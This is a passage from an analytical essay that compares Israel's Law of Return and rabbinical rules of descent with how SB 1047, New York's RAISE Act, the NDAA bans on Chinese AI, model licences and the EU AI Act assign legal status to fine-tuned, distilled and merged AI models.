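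War, emigration and poor record-keeping have left many families with incomplete papers, which applicants can sometimes supplement with other evidence. Nefesh B'Nefesh, which helps Jews move to Israel from North America, tells applicants who cannot get a rabbi's letter to discuss alternatives with the Jewish Agency's representative. Nativ's consuls may ask for further documents.

Under Israel's Citizenship Law, immigrants who obtained citizenship through false information, such as a forged document, can lose it even after they have settled. The interior minister can cancel it during the first three years, and a court can do so after that. Conversions can also be revoked. In the Erez case, the Supreme Court of Israel let a conversion court revoke a woman's conversion because she had never intended to live as an observant Jew, but stressed that its decision covered only fraud.

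### Accepted as immigrants, questioned at marriage

Israel has no civil marriage, and rabbinical courts have exclusive jurisdiction over the marriage and divorce of Jews. An immigrant like Vera can become a citizen but cannot marry a Jew in these courts. An immigrant whose mother is Jewish but whose papers do not satisfy the judges cannot marry a Jew there either.

McGonigle and Herman cite an estimate that nearly a million people have come from the former Soviet Union under the Law of Return. In the early 2020s, Israel's official statistics classed roughly half a million residents as neither Jewish nor Arab. Most were immigrants from the former Soviet Union or members of their families. The half-million figure excludes people whom the state registers as Jews but whose Jewishness a rabbinical court doubts. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola estimated that about 14 million people worldwide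 were Jews by a religious definition, while more than 23 million could immigrate under the Law of Return.

Israel's rabbinical courts sometimes reopen their own findings that a person is Jewish. A rabbinical court that had confirmed a soldier's Jewish status when she married opened a second inquiry, this time with genetic tests, when she sought a divorce. ITIM, an Israeli organisation that helps people deal with the religious authorities, represented her. The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbinic court judge criticizes Judaism inquisitors* reports that a judge of the country's highest rabbinical court condemned the whole system of inquiries.

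Israel Hayom (2024) reported another divorce case, in which the Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, ruled that a rabbinical court could not insist on investigating the wife's Jewishness first. The rabbinical court responded by dismissing the divorce request.

An inquiry into one person can also cast doubt on the Jewish status of relatives who never applied for anything. The Chief Rabbinate and the administration of the rabbinical courts eventually agreed not to use information from one case to check other citizens' status. The Jerusalem Post's *Court bans rabbinate's Jewish status probes* reports that the High Court gave this agreement the force of a ruling.

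### Two kinds of DNA test

The state and the rabbinical courts have both used DNA tests as evidence of ancestry. In 2013, Masha Yakerson, a student whose family came from Russia, tried to join an organised trip to Israel for young Jews. The organisers told her to take a DNA test first and said she would need one to immigrate.

According to a press report that McGonigle and Herman quote, Israeli consulates required a test for Russian-speaking children born outside marriage if nobody had registered the birth before the child turned three. The Prime Minister's Office said the aim was to establish a "family bond", not Jewishness. Such a test checks whether one person is another's child. It can replace a missing birth certificate, but somebody still has to prove that the parent or grandparent was a Jew.

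Rabbinical courts have gone further by testing mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes that children inherit only from their mothers. This DNA follows the same line of descent as the matrilineal principle. Rabbi Yosef Carmel, who supports the tests, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Court rules against Liberman in favor of Jewishness DNA testing* that 40 per cent of Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived mainly in central and eastern Europe, descend from four women. An immigrant with the same mitochondrial DNA as one of those women would have some evidence of a Jewish maternal line.

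Tofanelli, Taglioli and colleagues (2014), in *Mitochondrial and Y chromosome haplotype motifs as diagnostic markers of Jewish ancestry*, measured how strong this evidence is. They searched a public genealogy database for DNA sequences associated with the four women. One sequence appeared in 74 of the 2,818 people who reported Jewish ancestry (2.6 per cent) and in 57 of the 27,651 others (0.2 per cent), making it about 13 times as common among those who reported Jewish ancestry.

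The probability that someone with a match is Jewish also depends on who takes the test. By Bayes' theorem, a match multiplies the odds that someone is Jewish by 13. If half the people tested are Jews, a match gives odds of 13 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. But only about one person in 550 worldwide is a Jew, so for someone picked at random a match raises the probability to about 2 per cent.

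Another of the four sequences was almost as common among non-Jews (2.5 per cent) as among Jews (3.3 per cent). Fewer than one in ten people who reported Jewish ancestry had any of the four, so not having one is very weak evidence against a claim. Tofanelli and colleagues concluded that such sequences are not reliable enough to establish a person's Jewish ancestry.

Better genetic testing would not remove the difficulty with converts, because a woman who converts keeps the DNA she was born with and passes it to her daughters, who are Jews. Mitochondrial replacement may also separate mitochondrial DNA from motherhood, since the child's mitochondria come from someone other than the woman who supplied the egg's nucleus. *Securing Maternal Identity* reports that Rabbi Asher Weiss, a leading authority on halakha, gives decisive weight to the woman who supplied the nucleus.

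The dispute over DNA tests is also about whether applicants are pressured to take them. In Religion News Service's *Israeli rabbinate under fire for pushing for DNA tests* (2019), Chief Rabbi David Lau said the tests were voluntary and only helped to clarify a case. Rabbi Seth Farber, who heads ITIM, replied that people who must prove their Jewishness to marry are not free to refuse. Farber's objection is persuasive when an applicant has no other evidence.

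The High Court dismissed a petition by the politician Avigdor Liberman and several immigrants against the DNA tests, finding too little evidence of discrimination. But it gave the Rabbinate a year to write clear rules, according to Ynet's *Chief Rabbinate to draft rules for testing Judaism in DNA*. Rabbinical judges disagree about the tests. The Jerusalem Post's *Supreme Rabbinical Court rules out DNA tests for Jewish status* reports that the Supreme Rabbinical Court has overturned demands for them in two cases.

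### Whose conversions count

Section 4B accepts converts but does not specify who may convert them. In *Rogachova v. Ministry of Interior* (2016), the state argued before the Supreme Court of Israel that a conversion performed in Israel should count only if it went through the state's own system. The court rejected this and accepted conversions by a "recognized Jewish community", meaning an established, active community that belongs to a recognised stream of Judaism. It described conversion under the Law of Return as a "public-civil act". Officials could deal with insincere converts case by case.

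The petitioners in Rogachova had converted in Orthodox communities. On 1 March 2021, the court extended recognition to Reform and Conservative conversions performed in Israel. The vote was eight to one, according to J-Wire's *High Court* (2021), and the petitions had been pending since 2005 while the state asked for delays. The judges limited their decision to civil status. Court president Esther Hayut wrote that the Knesset was free to define "conversion" differently.

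Aryeh Deri, then interior minister and leader of the ultra-Orthodox Shas party, promised a law recognising only Orthodox conversions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Israel's high court rules that non-Orthodox converts are Jews, entitled to citizenship* (2021). Knesset member Simcha Rothman later promoted a bill against non-Orthodox conversions, but it had stalled by September 2026, according to Avi Ben Har in *Zman Yisrael*.

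Other campaigners want to remove grandchildren from section 4A. They object that the grandchild clause admits people who are not Jews and may have little connection with Jewish life. In 2003, the law professor Ruth Gavison and the Orthodox rabbi Yaakov Medan proposed limiting grandchildren's eligibility as part of a wider agreement on religion and the state. Religious parties demanded the clause's repeal after the November 2022 election, and the incoming coalition agreed to set up a committee on the law. Masa's December 2025 list still included grandchildren.

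The latest bill would not change that clause. Limor Son Har-Melech, of the far-right party Otzma Yehudit, submitted it in November 2026, two days after the new Knesset was sworn in. It would add one Hebrew word, *kahalakha*, to section 4B, so that only people who had converted "according to halacha" would count as converts. On 12 November she was still seeking more signatures from other members, according to Arutz Sheva's Hebrew news site.

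The bill does not define "according to halacha". The Jerusalem Post's *Otzma Yehudit submits Law of Return change challenging Diaspora conversion* explains why that matters even among the Orthodox. In 2008 and 2009, the Supreme Rabbinical Court annulled conversions from the Rabbinate's own state system. The Chief Rabbinate does not recognise conversions by Giyur K'Halacha, a private network of Orthodox courts that converts about 220 people a year. The Reform movement in Israel converts about 234 a year and the Conservative movement about 92. If the phrase means "approved by the Chief Rabbinate", the bill would exclude Giyur K'Halacha's converts as well as Reform and Conservative ones. But a court could also read the phrase as covering the religious law of any Jewish movement.

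The bill makes no exception for conversions performed abroad, which Israel has long recognised. The Israel Democracy Institute concluded that people who converted through the Reform or Conservative movements overseas would no longer be able to immigrate as Jews. Some could still immigrate under section 4A, for example as the spouse or grandchild of a Jew.

While Son Har-Melech was seeking support, the Supreme Court recognised another private Orthodox conversion court, Ahavat Hager, in a case concerning Rosanie Michal Reyes, a Filipino carer who had converted there in 2018. Israel National News' *Supreme Court orders Israel to recognize private Orthodox conversions* (2026) reports that the ruling, on 12 November, was unanimous. Supreme Court President Isaac Amit quoted a Talmud passage in which rabbis warn a would-be convert about the suffering of the Jewish people, then accept the person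 if they still want to join.

The ruling requires the immigration authority to accept the court's converts, but the Chief Rabbinate can still refuse to marry them. The immigration authority applies a law meant to bring Jews and their families to Israel, while a rabbinical court decides whom a Jew may marry and whether a woman's children will be Jews. An immigration official can therefore admit Vera because of her father's father, while a rabbinical judge asks about her mother's mother.

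## The first position: a derivative takes the status of its base model

The simplest rule gives a derivative model the same status as its base model, however much the developer changed it. The Mishnah similarly bars the offspring of an unclean animal as food without anyone examining the offspring.

### Why status might follow the weights

The argument starts from the fact that most developers of derivatives add little. In the invented lineage, F's developer used very little computing compared with what went into B, so B could probably already do almost everything F can. If a legislature put duties on B's developer because B might help someone attack a power grid, it has the same reason to worry about F.

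An exemption for modified models would also be easy to exploit. A supplier under a ban could have a partner fine-tune its model for an afternoon and release it under a new name. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China raises this problem. The two chairmen compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. Models are harder for inspectors to find than radios on towers, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

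According to the report, anyone can also strip the safeguards from the latest open model of Zhipu, another Chinese company, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If such light retraining ended a model's legal status, the people who removed its safeguards would also escape the law.

The last argument is that a rule of descent is easy to apply, because an official needs only one fact about a model's past and no new test of its behaviour. Developers add derivatives to the Hub far faster than any agency could test them. Even the American military has only begun to work out how to assess models. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that Congress gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a framework for doing so. Regulators can enforce a ban by descent in the meantime.

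The argument that a developer adds little is weaker for distillation, because a student model contains none of its teacher's weights. The arguments from evasion and convenience apply equally to distilled and fine-tuned models. Legislators who wanted derivatives to inherit a status have therefore disagreed about whether to include distilled models.

### California's SB 1047 and copies of a model

California's SB 1047 would have made inheritance part of a safety law. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It applied to "covered models", which at first meant those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It also defined a "covered model derivative", a category with four parts:

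- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with computing below a set threshold
- a copy combined with other software

Every item on the list is a copy, so under the bill a model was a derivative only if it was built from another model's weights. A student model trained on a covered model's answers was not a derivative, though it could itself be a covered model if its training was large enough.

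Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. That amount of computing was 30 per cent of the computing threshold for an original model to be covered. If the fine-tuning did not meet both conditions, the result remained a derivative of the original.

The duties stayed with the developer of the covered model and did not pass to the person who made the derivative. A hospital that fine-tuned a covered model on its own records, for example, would have had none of them. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and had to be able to shut down the model and any derivatives still under its control.

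This arrangement protected small developers by making large ones responsible for other people's modifications. Companies that publish their weights objected that they cannot supervise what others do with them. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the $10 million threshold in August 2024 and presented it as protection for startups that fine-tune open models. The threshold also helped original developers by making whoever heavily modified a model responsible for the result. But a company planning an $11 million fine-tune would have had a strong reason to spend $9 million instead and leave the duties with the original developer.

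In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and warned that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He was criticising how the bill chose which models to cover. This applies to inheritance only indirectly, because if the bill covers the wrong base models, it will also cover the wrong derivatives.

### New York's clause on distillation

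New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered distilled models, unlike SB 1047. It defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million.

The law firm Cooley's account of the act, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, places the $5 million figure in the definition of a "large developer" instead. This makes little practical difference. Every directly trained frontier model had already cost more than $100 million, so a $5 million minimum could only matter for distilled ones.

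The clause had two limits. First, the act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. A student much weaker than its teacher did not clearly qualify, so status depended on capability as well as descent. Second, the clause covered only one generation, because the teacher had to be a frontier model through its own training. A student's student was exempt, much as Vera's son Max has no right of his own under the Law of Return.

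The duties applied to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a startup that trained a single student model for $6 million was not covered. The clause would mainly have stopped an established laboratory from avoiding the law by releasing only a distilled version of its largest model. The laboratory had to publish a safety protocol for the distilled version, hire an outside auditor every year and withhold the model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

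On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that removed the distillation clause. She had signed the original act on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and had set out her concerns in a memo. Cooley explains most of the changes as alignment with SB 53, the transparency law that California adopted after the veto of SB 1047, and gives no separate reason for dropping distillation. SB 53 has no distillation clause, so copying its definition of a frontier model would have removed New York's clause even if nobody had objected to it.

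The amended act defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A rival could now spend $50 million distilling a frontier model, and the resulting model would not count as a frontier model unless its own training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Bans that follow a model's origin

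Congress has instead banned AI by origin, in section 1532 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the American military. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the section bars the Department of Defense and its contractors from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or AI subject to foreign influence or control. It names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The prohibited systems, which the act calls "covered", have banned status in the terms used here.

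Section 1532 has no definition of a derivative model. It clearly applies to R1, but lawyers could argue either way about Perplexity's R1 1776.

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would settle that argument. Section 1651 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) names ten more Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, and would extend the ban to derivatives of AI from any of the named companies.

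The bill defines a derivative model as one whose weights, parameters or "training outputs" are "derived in whole or in material part from another artificial intelligence model". Its examples are fine-tuning, quantization, distillation and merging, and it adds "any other adaptation technique". The newsletter China Tech Bite reported the test as "substantially derived", but the definition in the committee's text uses "material part".

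R1 1776 would clearly be a derivative under this definition. The Llama model that Perplexity trained on R1 1776's outputs is a harder case because it is two steps removed from R1. The bill bans derivatives of the named companies' AI but does not separately mention derivatives of derivatives, so the Llama model would be banned only if a material part of it still derives from R1. That seems likely, since R1 1776 is a lightly altered R1, but the definition includes no way to measure it.

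The drafters evidently knew that partial descent raises this problem. Section 1650 of the same bill would require military suppliers to label AI outputs that draw on foreign propaganda. It would also require a Pentagon official to set "thresholds for materiality" for outputs only partly derived from it, but Section 1651 has no similar requirement.

Section 1651 would also affect the companies that make derivatives. At present, a "covered artificial intelligence company" is one with certain foreign ties. The bill would add any company that produces or provides a derivative of such a company's models, so an American developer could become a covered company by publishing one fine-tune of Qwen. Because the label would apply to the company as well as the fine-tune, the developer might reasonably worry about its other products. The bill would also require the defence secretary to issue guidance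 that, under the current act, the secretary need only "consider issuing".

The Senate bill makes clearance much harder to inherit than a ban. Section 1647 would require officials to review autonomous weapons, and AI used in lethal targeting, before the military fields them. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified, and each verification would last three years. A model would need only to derive in "material part" from a banned one to inherit the ban. This difference seems sensible for a military buyer, because using a dangerous system by mistake is usually worse than rejecting a harmless one.

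Officials would need to know where models come from to enforce the ban. Section 1652 would stop the Pentagon from signing a contract for goods or services that use AI until the contractor submitted a machine-readable "bill of materials" listing each model's supplier, origin, lineage and licence. The contractor would also have to be able to supply an updated version within 48 hours of a request. Applicants under the Law of Return similarly have to document their family history.

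None of these Senate provisions is law yet. The committee reported its bill on 15 June 2026. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill passed by the full House with a Senate text that only the committee had approved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the two chambers as still reconciling their versions. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the Senate bill by its number. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), a separate House proposal aimed at Chinese technology, is also only a bill.

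### Licences that pass to derivatives

Private licences have attached conditions to derivatives for longer than any of these laws. Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 require anyone who distributes a modified Llama model to include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Developers who train another model on Llama's outputs and distribute it need only begin its name with "Llama". Meta's earlier licences prohibited developers from using Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model.

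DeepSeek's Llama-based students show how loosely developers can treat such a term. The name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the required word near the end.

Google's Gemma Terms of Use, which cover the first three generations of its open Gemma models, go further than Meta's terms, under which a student inherits only part of its name. Google's terms define "Model Derivatives" to include a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Anyone who distributes such a student must pass on Google's restrictions on use, just as if the student contained Gemma's weights.

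However, a licence is weaker than a statute because it binds only people who accept it. A developer who collects Gemma's answers from a public website may never have accepted its terms. Those terms also tend to disappear from the records as developers build on one another's models.

### One parent or either parent

SB 1047 resembles a one-parent rule. A derivative's status depended on the model that supplied its weights, not on any teacher model, much as status under the matrilineal principle depends on the mother. Under the Senate bill, a banned ancestor through either the weights or the teacher is enough to ban the derivative. That is closer to the Mishnah's rule for a forbidden but valid marriage, in which the child takes the status of the parent whose status is flawed.

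DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B comes out differently under the two approaches. If lawmakers trace only weights, it is a Meta model and a ban on DeepSeek's models does not reach it. Under section 1651 it is a DeepSeek derivative. (DeepSeek also made it, so the existing ban covers it anyway, but it would not cover an identical student that an American company had trained.)

Halakha uses both kinds of rule, for different purposes. A legislature could likewise trace duties through weights alone and bans through both routes without contradicting itself. A rule that imposes duties has to identify a responsible developer, which is easier with a single line of descent. A ban is meant to keep something out, so legislators may care little which route it came by.

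An either-parent rule bans more models over time, because each merge or distillation that involves a banned model produces another one. The rabbis faced the same problem with mamzerim and chose not to expose flawed families that had mixed into the community. Section 1652 instead requires every contractor to investigate.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from leading American models and copy their abilities. If so, important abilities can pass from one model to another through outputs, which is part of the case for tracing them. The finding also complicates the idea of Chinese origin. If an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model, section 1651 treats the result as a Chinese derivative, even when the Chinese model got its abilities from an American one.

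### The burden on harmless derivatives

A rule that disregards what a developer changed will cover many models that nobody has reason to worry about. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, uses Qwen to run its customer service agent. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) announced an investigation of Airbnb and the maker of the Cursor coding tool for building on Chinese models. More strangely, a strict rule of descent gives R1 1776 the same status as the model whose censorship it was meant to correct.

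Defenders of the rule reply that nobody can be sure these models are harmless. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If so, a derivative that passes its tests may still have a flaw from its base model. This is a good reason for an army to refuse the model. It is a weaker reason to stop a travel company from using it to answer questions about refunds, because a hidden flaw would do much less harm there.

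Another reply is that the law can provide exceptions. The defence secretary can already waive section 1532 case by case, but according to AI Law Wiki, only for scientific research, training, evaluation or national security functions such as counterterrorism. A developer cannot obtain a waiver just by showing that its model is safe.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill proposed in 2025, would have come closer to this position. As PYMNTS describes it, a federal council would keep a list of AI models from adversarial states, and agencies could not use those models without an exemption. A product could come off the list if there was credible evidence that no foreign adversary controlled or influenced it. Perplexity could argue that China does not control R1 1776. It would have more trouble arguing that China did not influence the model, since DeepSeek set almost all of the weights.

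Exceptions of this kind also weaken the argument from convenience. If most developers of derivatives could apply for removal, officials would again have to examine models one at a time, which the rule of descent was meant to avoid. Allowing only a few to apply would reduce that work, but the exception would then do little for harmless models.

A lighter inherited burden may be better. Three people told Reuters in November 2026 that the Trump administration was considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The aim is to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models without restricting the models, though it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Under such a rule, a derivative would inherit a label. Some harmless models would still be labelled,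 but their developers would lose some customers rather than the whole market, as they would under a ban.

### The rule applied to F, D, M and E

For the Senate bill, suppose that X's supplier is one of the named Chinese companies and that B's developer is American.

| Model | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | Section 1651 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A derivative of B | Outside the distillation clause | No banned ancestor |
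| D | Not a derivative | Probably too cheap to count | No banned ancestor |
| M | A derivative of B | Outside the distillation clause | Banned if X is a "material part" |
| E | A derivative if it is still a copy of B | Unclear | Unclear |

F is the easy case. Its developer fine-tuned it with one three-hundredth of the computing power set as SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, so the bill would have treated F as a derivative of B. B's developer would have had to take reasonable care that F caused no critical harm, and F's developer would have had no duties.

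SB 1047 would not have treated D as a derivative, because D has none of B's weights. The RAISE Act is the only American safety law that covers student models, but it would not have covered D either. Its two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, imply a price of about $1 million per 10²⁴ operations. At that rate D cost $2 million to train, which is below the Act's $5 million minimum. A ban by origin has no minimum cost, and if B had been Alibaba's model, section 1651 would have covered both F and D.

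M inherits covered status from B through both parents. Whether it also inherits X's ban depends on how officials measure a "material part". M's weights are B + 0.7f + 0.3x, where f and x are the changes that the two fine-tunes made to B's weights. If each fine-tune shifted the weights by about 1 per cent, X's supplier contributed 30 per cent of the combined changes but only about 0.3 per cent of M as a whole. The bill lists merging as a way of making a derivative, which suggests that its drafters would measure X's share of the changes, though the definition's wording fits either measure.

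SB 1047 did not specify whether to add together the compute used in successive fine-tunes. E's seven fine-tunes of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP total 3.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the bill's threshold, although each is far below it. E could therefore have been a derivative of B or a new covered model with a different responsible developer.

The loss of E's records is a more serious difficulty, because a rule of descent cannot classify a model of unknown descent. Lawmakers have to add a presumption, and for a model like E, their choice of presumption matters more than the rule. The Talmud's rabbis presumed that families were fit unless someone challenged them. Section 1652 contains no presumption in the contractor's favour. A company that offered E to the Pentagon could not state E's lineage, so the Pentagon could not sign the contract, even if no banned company had ever been involved with the model.

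## The second position: status depends on how much was changed

Under the second position, responsibility for a model depends on how much it was changed. After a small change, the original developer remains responsible. A large enough change creates a new model, and whoever made the change is responsible for it.

### The case for measuring the change

Product law already ties a product's status to how much it was changed. Under the EU's Blue Guide, an official handbook on product rules, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. A workshop might become a manufacturer by rebuilding a van as an ambulance, but not by fitting new tyres.

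The same reasoning suits AI models because developers can only answer for what they know. A hospital that fine-tunes B on its own records can describe what it added but cannot document how B's developer trained B. But if another company retrains B on trillions of words, B's developer cannot know how the resulting model will behave.

A rule of this kind needs a measure of change. One option is the amount of computing used in fine-tuning, which developers can calculate without anyone having to agree on which tests reveal a change in behaviour. For most large language models, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed for training is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model is trained on). If the hospital's base model had 70 billion weights and its records came to 100 million tokens, the fine-tuning would take about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰)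 × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The hospital could work this out before it booked any hardware.

### The European Commission's one-third criterion

The EU has the most developed rule of this type. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as the provider when one company modifies another's model.

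The Act has two levels of covered status. A model is probably "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. B, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is well inside the upper level.

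Under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It counts using more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same fine-tuning data takes more computing on a larger model. In the formula above, the number of weights is the same for the original training and for ordinary fine-tuning, so it cancels out, and one third of the computing means about one third of the data. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the original model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need another 6 trillion to reach the threshold. DeepSeek made its six small distilled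 R1 models with 800,000 samples, which is only 8 billion tokens even at 10,000 tokens per sample.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Modifications that large are conceivable, though. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite an estimate that the later stages of training may have taken 40 per cent of all the computing for OpenAI's o1 model, which would be two thirds of the computing used in the earlier stages. OpenAI was working on its own model, but an outside company that used proportionally as much computing to modify someone else's would be far over the threshold.

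For the ordinary duties, a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. A model changed enough to count as new therefore keeps the base model's level of regulation, as it would under the first position.

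The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments that took effect in July appear to have left the test for modifiers unchanged, since the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of them, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to it.

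### Who answers for a lightly modified model

The AI Act still covers a fine-tune below the threshold, but the guidelines don't directly state who has the duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. The Commission partly justifies the threshold on the grounds that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above one third will change the systemic risk. This supports Orrick's reading because it implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

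SB 1047 would have divided responsibility in much the same way and left original developers with the same practical problem. The AI Act does not require a modifier to tell the original provider what it has done. Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. That may work for a company with a few business customers, but a company that publishes its weights has no such relationship with most of the people who download them, and restrictive terms could disqualify it from the exemptions the Act gives open-source models.

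A modifier may also become the provider without meeting the threshold if it markets the model under its own name or trademark, as Orrick suggests based on the Blue Guide. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but they think the name must be the company's own, not an invented one such as "UnicornGPT". If regulators applied this exception widely, the threshold would have little effect, because developers usually rename their fine-tunes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* points against a wide reading, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

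The threshold does not apply to the original developer. If B's developer spent another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on B, the result would legally still be the same model, with the same duties. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An earlier draft would have applied the one-third test to the original developer too, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft with the final text, reports that the test now applies only to outside developers. This makes sense if the test is meant to identify the responsible company, since that company has not changed.

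Sometimes it is unclear who is modifying the model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over its weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it regards control of the weights as an important factor.

### Three thresholds for one fine-tune

F's developer fine-tuned B with 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is one third of the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train B, or 10²⁶ FLOP. F's developer used a thousandth of that, so it does not become a provider, and B's developer is responsible for F.

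This calculation requires F's developer to know how much computing went into B, a figure many companies keep secret. If the developer cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for all others.

| What F's developer knows about its base model | Threshold (FLOP) | F's computing as a share of it |
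|---|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 0.1% |
| Total unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Total unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 300% |

Only the first two rows could describe B, and F is below the threshold in both. But someone who fine-tuned B with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be far below the threshold if B's total compute were public and above it if the total were secret. B's developer can therefore lower the threshold thirtyfold for everyone else by keeping the total secret.

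If F's developer had started from a smaller model of undisclosed size (third row), the same fine-tune would be three times over the threshold, even though the base model would be less dangerous than B. The substitute figures seem to be set as if an undisclosed total were close to the legal minimum, which is a poor guess for the largest models.

### What counts toward D's total

An outside developer used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train D, a small student model, on B's answers. Whether D inherits anything from B depends on how the Commission counts the compute used to produce those answers.

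For a model that may pose a systemic risk, the European Commission starts from the principle that all computing that contributed to the model's abilities should count. It then makes three decisions that matter for students:

- Computing used to generate private training data counts, including data that the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count.
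- Computing used to generate publicly available data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text.
- Computing used to train the teacher does not count.

D's total therefore excludes B's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it includes the computing used to run B to produce the answers if the answers are private. Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it, for a total of roughly 2 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. If B had a trillion weights and D's developer generated 500 billion tokens, that would add 2 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹¹ = 10²⁴ FLOP and bring D's total to 3 × 10²⁴. If somebody else had already published the same answers, D's total would stay at 2 × 10²⁴, although the student model would be identical.

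Either total makes D a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk level. Hacker and Holweg argue that distillation by another company generally produces a new model instead of a modified one. D's developer would then have the ordinary duties of a provider for the whole of D. F is probably the more capable model, but its developer would have none of these duties because B's developer is still responsible for F.

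Nobody has systemic-risk duties for D unless the Commission designates it separately. Hacker and Holweg would close this gap by presuming that a student distilled from a model above a threshold has its teacher's capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. That would bring back inheritance for distilled models, the case in which counting compute works worst.

The result would also differ if B's own developer had made D. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a single model, so D might then be part of B and share its status. As with the Llama model that DeepSeek trained, who developed the model could matter more than its weights.

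### California's SB 53

SB 53 adds amounts of computing together instead of comparing them. It applies to "frontier models", which are those trained with a total of more than 10²⁶ operations. The AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule of January 2025 that the government later rescinded, used the same figure to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

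In the statute's text, as published by CounselStack, the total covers the computing for the first training run and for any later material modifications, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The difficulty comes from the end of the clause, which describes these modifications as ones that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

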